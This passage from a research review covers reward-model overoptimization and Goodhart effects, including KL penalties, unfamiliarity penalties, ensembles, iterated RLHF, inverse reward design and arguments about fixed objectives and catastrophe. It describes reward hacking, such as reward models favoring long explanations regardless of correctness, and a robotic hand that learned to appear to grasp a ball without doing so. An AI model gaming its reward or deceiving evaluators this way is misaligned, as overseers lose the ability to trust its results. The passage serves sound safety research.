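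Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations over many steps. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four of their five environments, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

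| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

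Any penalty was far better than none. The largest further gain was in glucose control and came from comparing situations as well as actions. Switching from KL to chi-squared divergence mattered less, and the chatbot's improvement of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between its KL runs. These figures are optimistic because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not identify without a gold measure.

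### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A limit on the whole distribution discourages every rare answer, including rare good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider such limits too conservative. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, they instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. Best-of-n sampling then selects the answer for which the reward minus a multiple of this error is highest. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers, but no human labels.

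Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
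| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline, and the reward model still helped a little. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most familiar-looking answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score, so the reward model's ranking was making the selection worse. Yu and colleagues explain that on harder problems the reward model rewards surface features of good answers, such as long step-by-step explanations, whether or not the answer is correct.

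No limit on distance from the reference policy can solve the problem when the questions lie outside the reward model's fitted range, because its scores can then be unreliable even for the policy's typical answers. An easy check is to run the penalty alone, without the reward model. If that gives better results than using both, the reward model needs repair.

The reward model's internal features were still useful when its scores were not. On GSM8K at n = 512, the version that predicted these features reached 81.0 percent, while one that predicted a random network's features reached at most 74.9 percent. A more accurate predictor did no better, apparently because it also learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers.

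The penalty has no general guarantee, since the supporting theorem covers only a simplified linear setting. It can reject a correct answer for being unusual and accept a wrong one that looks ordinary. Some of the gain may come from the penalty favoring answers that followed the required format. The experiments only selected among 512 samples, whereas reinforcement learning could train a policy to produce wrong answers that look familiar.

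### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Another sign of unfamiliarity is disagreement between models. A developer can train several reward models and use their lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of their scores. This requires more computation but no gold judge, and it works only when the models make different errors.

The fertilizer example shows how badly agreement between models can mislead. Suppose several analysts each collect 100 observations at x between 0 and 2, with random error of 0.1, and each fits a straight line. At x = 20 their predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.3, but all are about 18 too high. If they fitted parabolas, the standard deviation would be about 12, a clear warning. An ensemble of models that are all too simple therefore looks most trustworthy when model insufficiency is worst.

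Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same base model, can share errors in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, which Yu and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Limits on fitted models in engineering design

Engineers face the same problem when they optimize a design against a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the results of a slow simulator. The optimizer tends to find designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Conservative objective models address this by training the surrogate with a penalty on optimistic predictions for designs unlike the training data.

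In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) used a simpler rule. They fitted an ensemble of five neural networks to part of a database of 150,000 aerodynamic simulations. For each candidate wing, they measured the average distance to the 20 nearest training cases and rejected the wing if that distance exceeded a fixed limit. They set the limit so that 95 percent of a separate set of ordinary cases would pass.

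The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were far too narrow. Its 95 percent intervals contained all 14 relevant outputs in only 17.5 percent of ordinary test cases. Fath Lipaei and colleagues widened the intervals using the errors on the separate set, which raised coverage to 94.7 percent. On deliberately extreme cases, the widened intervals had only 73.8 percent coverage, so the distance limit was still needed.

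They then searched 16,384 wing shapes. About 82 percent met the distance limit at all three flight speeds, and 2,998 also met the requirements on lift, stability and load. They settled on 20 wings before running any new simulations, then simulated each one at the three speeds. All outputs fell within the predicted intervals in 58 of the 60 simulations, and every simulation met the hard requirements. The average error was about the same as on ordinary test cases, so there was no sign that the optimizer had exploited the surrogate.

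The test covered designs that the optimizer chose, but it didn't isolate the effect of the distance limit, because the wings also had to satisfy requirements based on the widened intervals. The new simulations came from the same simulator as the training data. That simulator assumes smooth airflow without friction, so a wing that stalls in real air could still have passed.

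## Improving the proxy with data and better specifications

Limiting the optimization doesn't correct the proxy's errors. Correcting them requires information about cases outside the range the proxy was fitted on, which can come from new data or from a more careful reading of the designer's specification.

### Why the range of the data matters more than its amount

In the fertilizer example, an analyst fits a straight line to a goal that also contains a small squared term, −0.05x². Suppose each observation now has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With n observations spread evenly from 0 to L, the standard error of the squared term's coefficient is about 0.5 × √180 / (L²√n). The coefficient of −0.05 is two standard errors from zero when the standard error is 0.025.

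| Range of x | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4,500 |
| 0 to 3 | 890 |
| 0 to 4 | 280 |
| 0 to 10 | about 7 |

Doubling the range helps detect the term as much as collecting 16 times as many observations. Two standard errors is still a weak standard, since an analyst who requires it would miss the term about half the time. Detecting the term is also much easier than predicting from it. With 280 observations between 0 and 4, the predicted goal at x = 20 is uncertain by about 8, so the analyst can tell that the line is unreliable but not where the goal peaks.

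Collecting data over a wider range also helps reveal regime change. On the plot where fertilizer poisons the soil beyond x = 5, a single measurement at x = 6 would be about 3 below the earlier trend, which is six times the standard deviation of the noise.

The amount of data does matter when there is very little of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

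### How much optimization the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, relates the number of comparisons to how far the policy should move. The best attainable gain over the starting policy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M here is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence in nats.

In the model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, and the lower one applies.

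1. The starting policy chooses answers without knowing their rewards. A policy within K nats of it can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer in the data. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average only by an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

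With p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to a million raises the second ceiling only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ. The proof also includes a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the lower ceiling. The dataset contains a comparison of every pair in a fixed set of about √(2M) answers.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a curve in log M, 0.803 for one in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M.

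The experiment therefore shows clearly that returns to data diminish fast, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. Over this range of M, the two curves differ by at most about 4 percent of their total rise. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many samples. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule alone cannot set K, but a developer who has found the gold peak at one data size could use it to estimate the peak at another. This advice depends more on the theory than on the experiment, because the reported fits concern the peak's height, not its distance from the starting policy.

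A step in the proof also helps to diagnose a decline. Suppose the proxy equals the posterior mean, which is the average true reward of an answer given the comparisons and a correct prior. Then, for any policy that relies only on those comparisons, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward. Loosening the KL limit can only raise the expected proxy reward, so the expected true reward would level off and never decline. A decline is therefore a sign of a misfitted proxy, either because the model was too simple or because its prior was wrong. However, the equality holds only on average over all the goals that the prior allows. If a curve was equally likely to bend up or down, a straight line could be the correct average prediction and still fail badly on a particular plot of land.

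### Relabeling as the policy moves

Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose the comparisons in advance. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy, so that the fitted range moves with the policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding them up gives

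R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so relabeling adds βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.48 with a gain of 1.79. Four rounds covering the same total distance gain 4.28. The predicted peak also moves out to four times the original distance. The α term does not change, so relabeling corrects the error that causes the decline and leaves the loss to ordinary noise as it was.

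This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round. It cannot hold for very large k, because it would imply an unlimited gain from ever smaller steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested relabeling over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against much smaller reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but had not disappeared by the fourth, and for most methods the improvements shrank after the third. These diminishing returns are consistent with the log k term. The decrease in overoptimization suggests that the coefficients do not stay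 constant, though here they changed for the better.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Wolf and colleagues also tried a constant-size sample from all rounds. This did worse than pooling everything, so part of the benefit came from the amount of data, which is not surprising with only 1,000 comparisons per round.

Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the policy could move from that version. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting breaks the formula's assumption that distances add up across rounds, so the formula is more useful as an argument for relabeling than as a prediction of how much relabeling will help.

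Relabeling also reproduces the labelers' errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behavior.

### Reading a written objective as evidence

A hand-written objective also has a fitted range, which is the set of situations its author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such an objective as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target across dirt and grass, and later encounters lava, which the designer never considered.

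1. The designer writes a reward that works on a training map without lava. In one version it is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
2. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior on the training map. The probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to exp(bV), where V is the true value of the behavior it produces there and b reflects how competent the designer is.
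3. Bayes' rule converts this into a probability for each candidate true reward. Candidates that differ only in how they value lava would make the same behavior look equally good on the training map, so the written reward cannot distinguish between them.
4. The robot samples candidates from this distribution and chooses the route with the best worst-case score.

The last step is essential. Suppose a shortcut through lava scores 5 before counting the lava, a detour scores 4, and the value of the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut still scores 5 on average, so a robot that maximized the average score would drive through the lava. A robot that maximized the worst-case score would take the detour, because the shortcut could score as low as −5.

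Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps with 5 percent lava. In the version closest to model insufficiency, the robot received 50 numerical readings for each map cell instead of the terrain's name. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so its value for lava was arbitrary. A robot that maximized this reward literally often entered the lava, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. In another test, the readings from two sensors had always matched in training but differed on lava, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

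Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labeled some lava as "target", which discarded the information that the later inference needed.

The method works only if the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as a color, probably no linear reward on color values would capture what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates can come from a richer class than the rewards a designer is able to write, which eases this limit but does not remove it. The method also assumes that designers do not make systematic mistakes. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer questions.

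A designer can also directly widen the range the proxy is fitted on. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as separate pieces of evidence. Writing separate rewards took less work than writing one reward for all the environments, and it led to better behavior.

### When the specification omits something people value

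Caution about unfamiliar cases does not help if the harm consists of familiar things becoming scarce. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where limited resources must be divided among several attributes that people value. The proxy includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The goal is the sum of all four attributes, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

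| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Goal at its peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its peak | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide at first because revenue and engagement start out low, and improving them does little harm to diversity and well-being. Eventually the harm from each further gain outweighs the benefit, and the goal ends below its starting value. Something similar may have happened with the medical policy that gained completeness but lost accuracy.

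Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also prove conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, this happens when gains in some attributes cannot make up for an unlimited fall in another, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. These results assume that the optimizer pursues the proxy to its limit and that the attributes compete for the same resources. The loss is bounded if omitted attributes have a high floor, such as the zero in the table.

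Regularly revising the proxy can avoid the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the proxy according to the current state can gain value even if the optimizer behaves as badly as the proxy allows. In the table, a person reviewing the proxy at the middle stage would find all four attributes equal and have no reason to keep shifting resources.

### Whether a fixed proxy can be good enough

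Researchers disagree about how much such repairs can achieve. Manheim and Garrabrant write that model insufficiency comes from simplification and inaccuracy "and not a fundamental issue" with building an accurate enough estimator. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim writes that extremal mistakes "should be avoidable", though not easily.

The first claim follows largely from the definition, which assumes that the same relation holds inside and outside the observed range. It does not specify how much data a better model needs, and nobody can confirm the assumption with data from that range alone. Manheim's claim is also conditional, because he advises against unconstrained optimization of a fixed metric and so is defending a proxy that people keep checking and correcting.

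*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to lead a sufficiently capable optimizer to catastrophe. Such objectives include reward models trained on comparisons and rewards based on a written constitution. The paper proves that a safe objective must contain at least D/a bits of information about what the designer wants. Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over possible environments, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If most outcomes are out of reach, the objective has to rank a huge number of alternatives correctly.

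For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The result is very sensitive to these inputs. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, optimizing an uninformed objective scores about 0.001, and a is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That much data is easy to store, but each comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. The total reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes terabytes.

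The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement stays large because all the outcomes in a group are about equally attainable, and they consider the extreme case where either all of a group is attainable or none of it is. Equal attainability seems doubtful for broad groups. If a capable agent cannot bring about one specific future in which the power grid stays on, it can probably bring about another, and a would then be close to 1.

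The theorems cover only objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the objective as the agent acts. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a small amount of information can support a useful proxy if the optimization is weak enough. Both points are compatible with Manheim's advice.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the point where optimization begins to do harm "cannot be located ex ante". They build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that harm depends on how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is, and argue that nobody can know that tail because nobody can write human goals as a formula. They therefore want a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the size of the model.

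But people may be able to judge individual cases even when nobody can write down the goal, and their judgments provide samples of the proxy's error. The formulas from Gao, Schulman and Hilton held up beyond the data they were fitted to and also predicted the peak for reward models of different sizes. This is evidence against the claim that the breaking point is always unpredictable, although a gold model is easier to predict than human goals. Maier and colleagues are right that ordinary samples provide little information about very rare, very large errors. A sudden regime change would also make this kind of forecast fail.

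Much therefore depends on whether people can check the results before they matter. Manheim's view is reasonable for a developer training a chatbot, who can score each new version and discard those past the peak. But an agent that manages a power grid could cause a blackout before anyone had scored the outcome. The case for strictly limiting such an agent requires only that nobody has found the breaking point yet, even if it could be found in principle.
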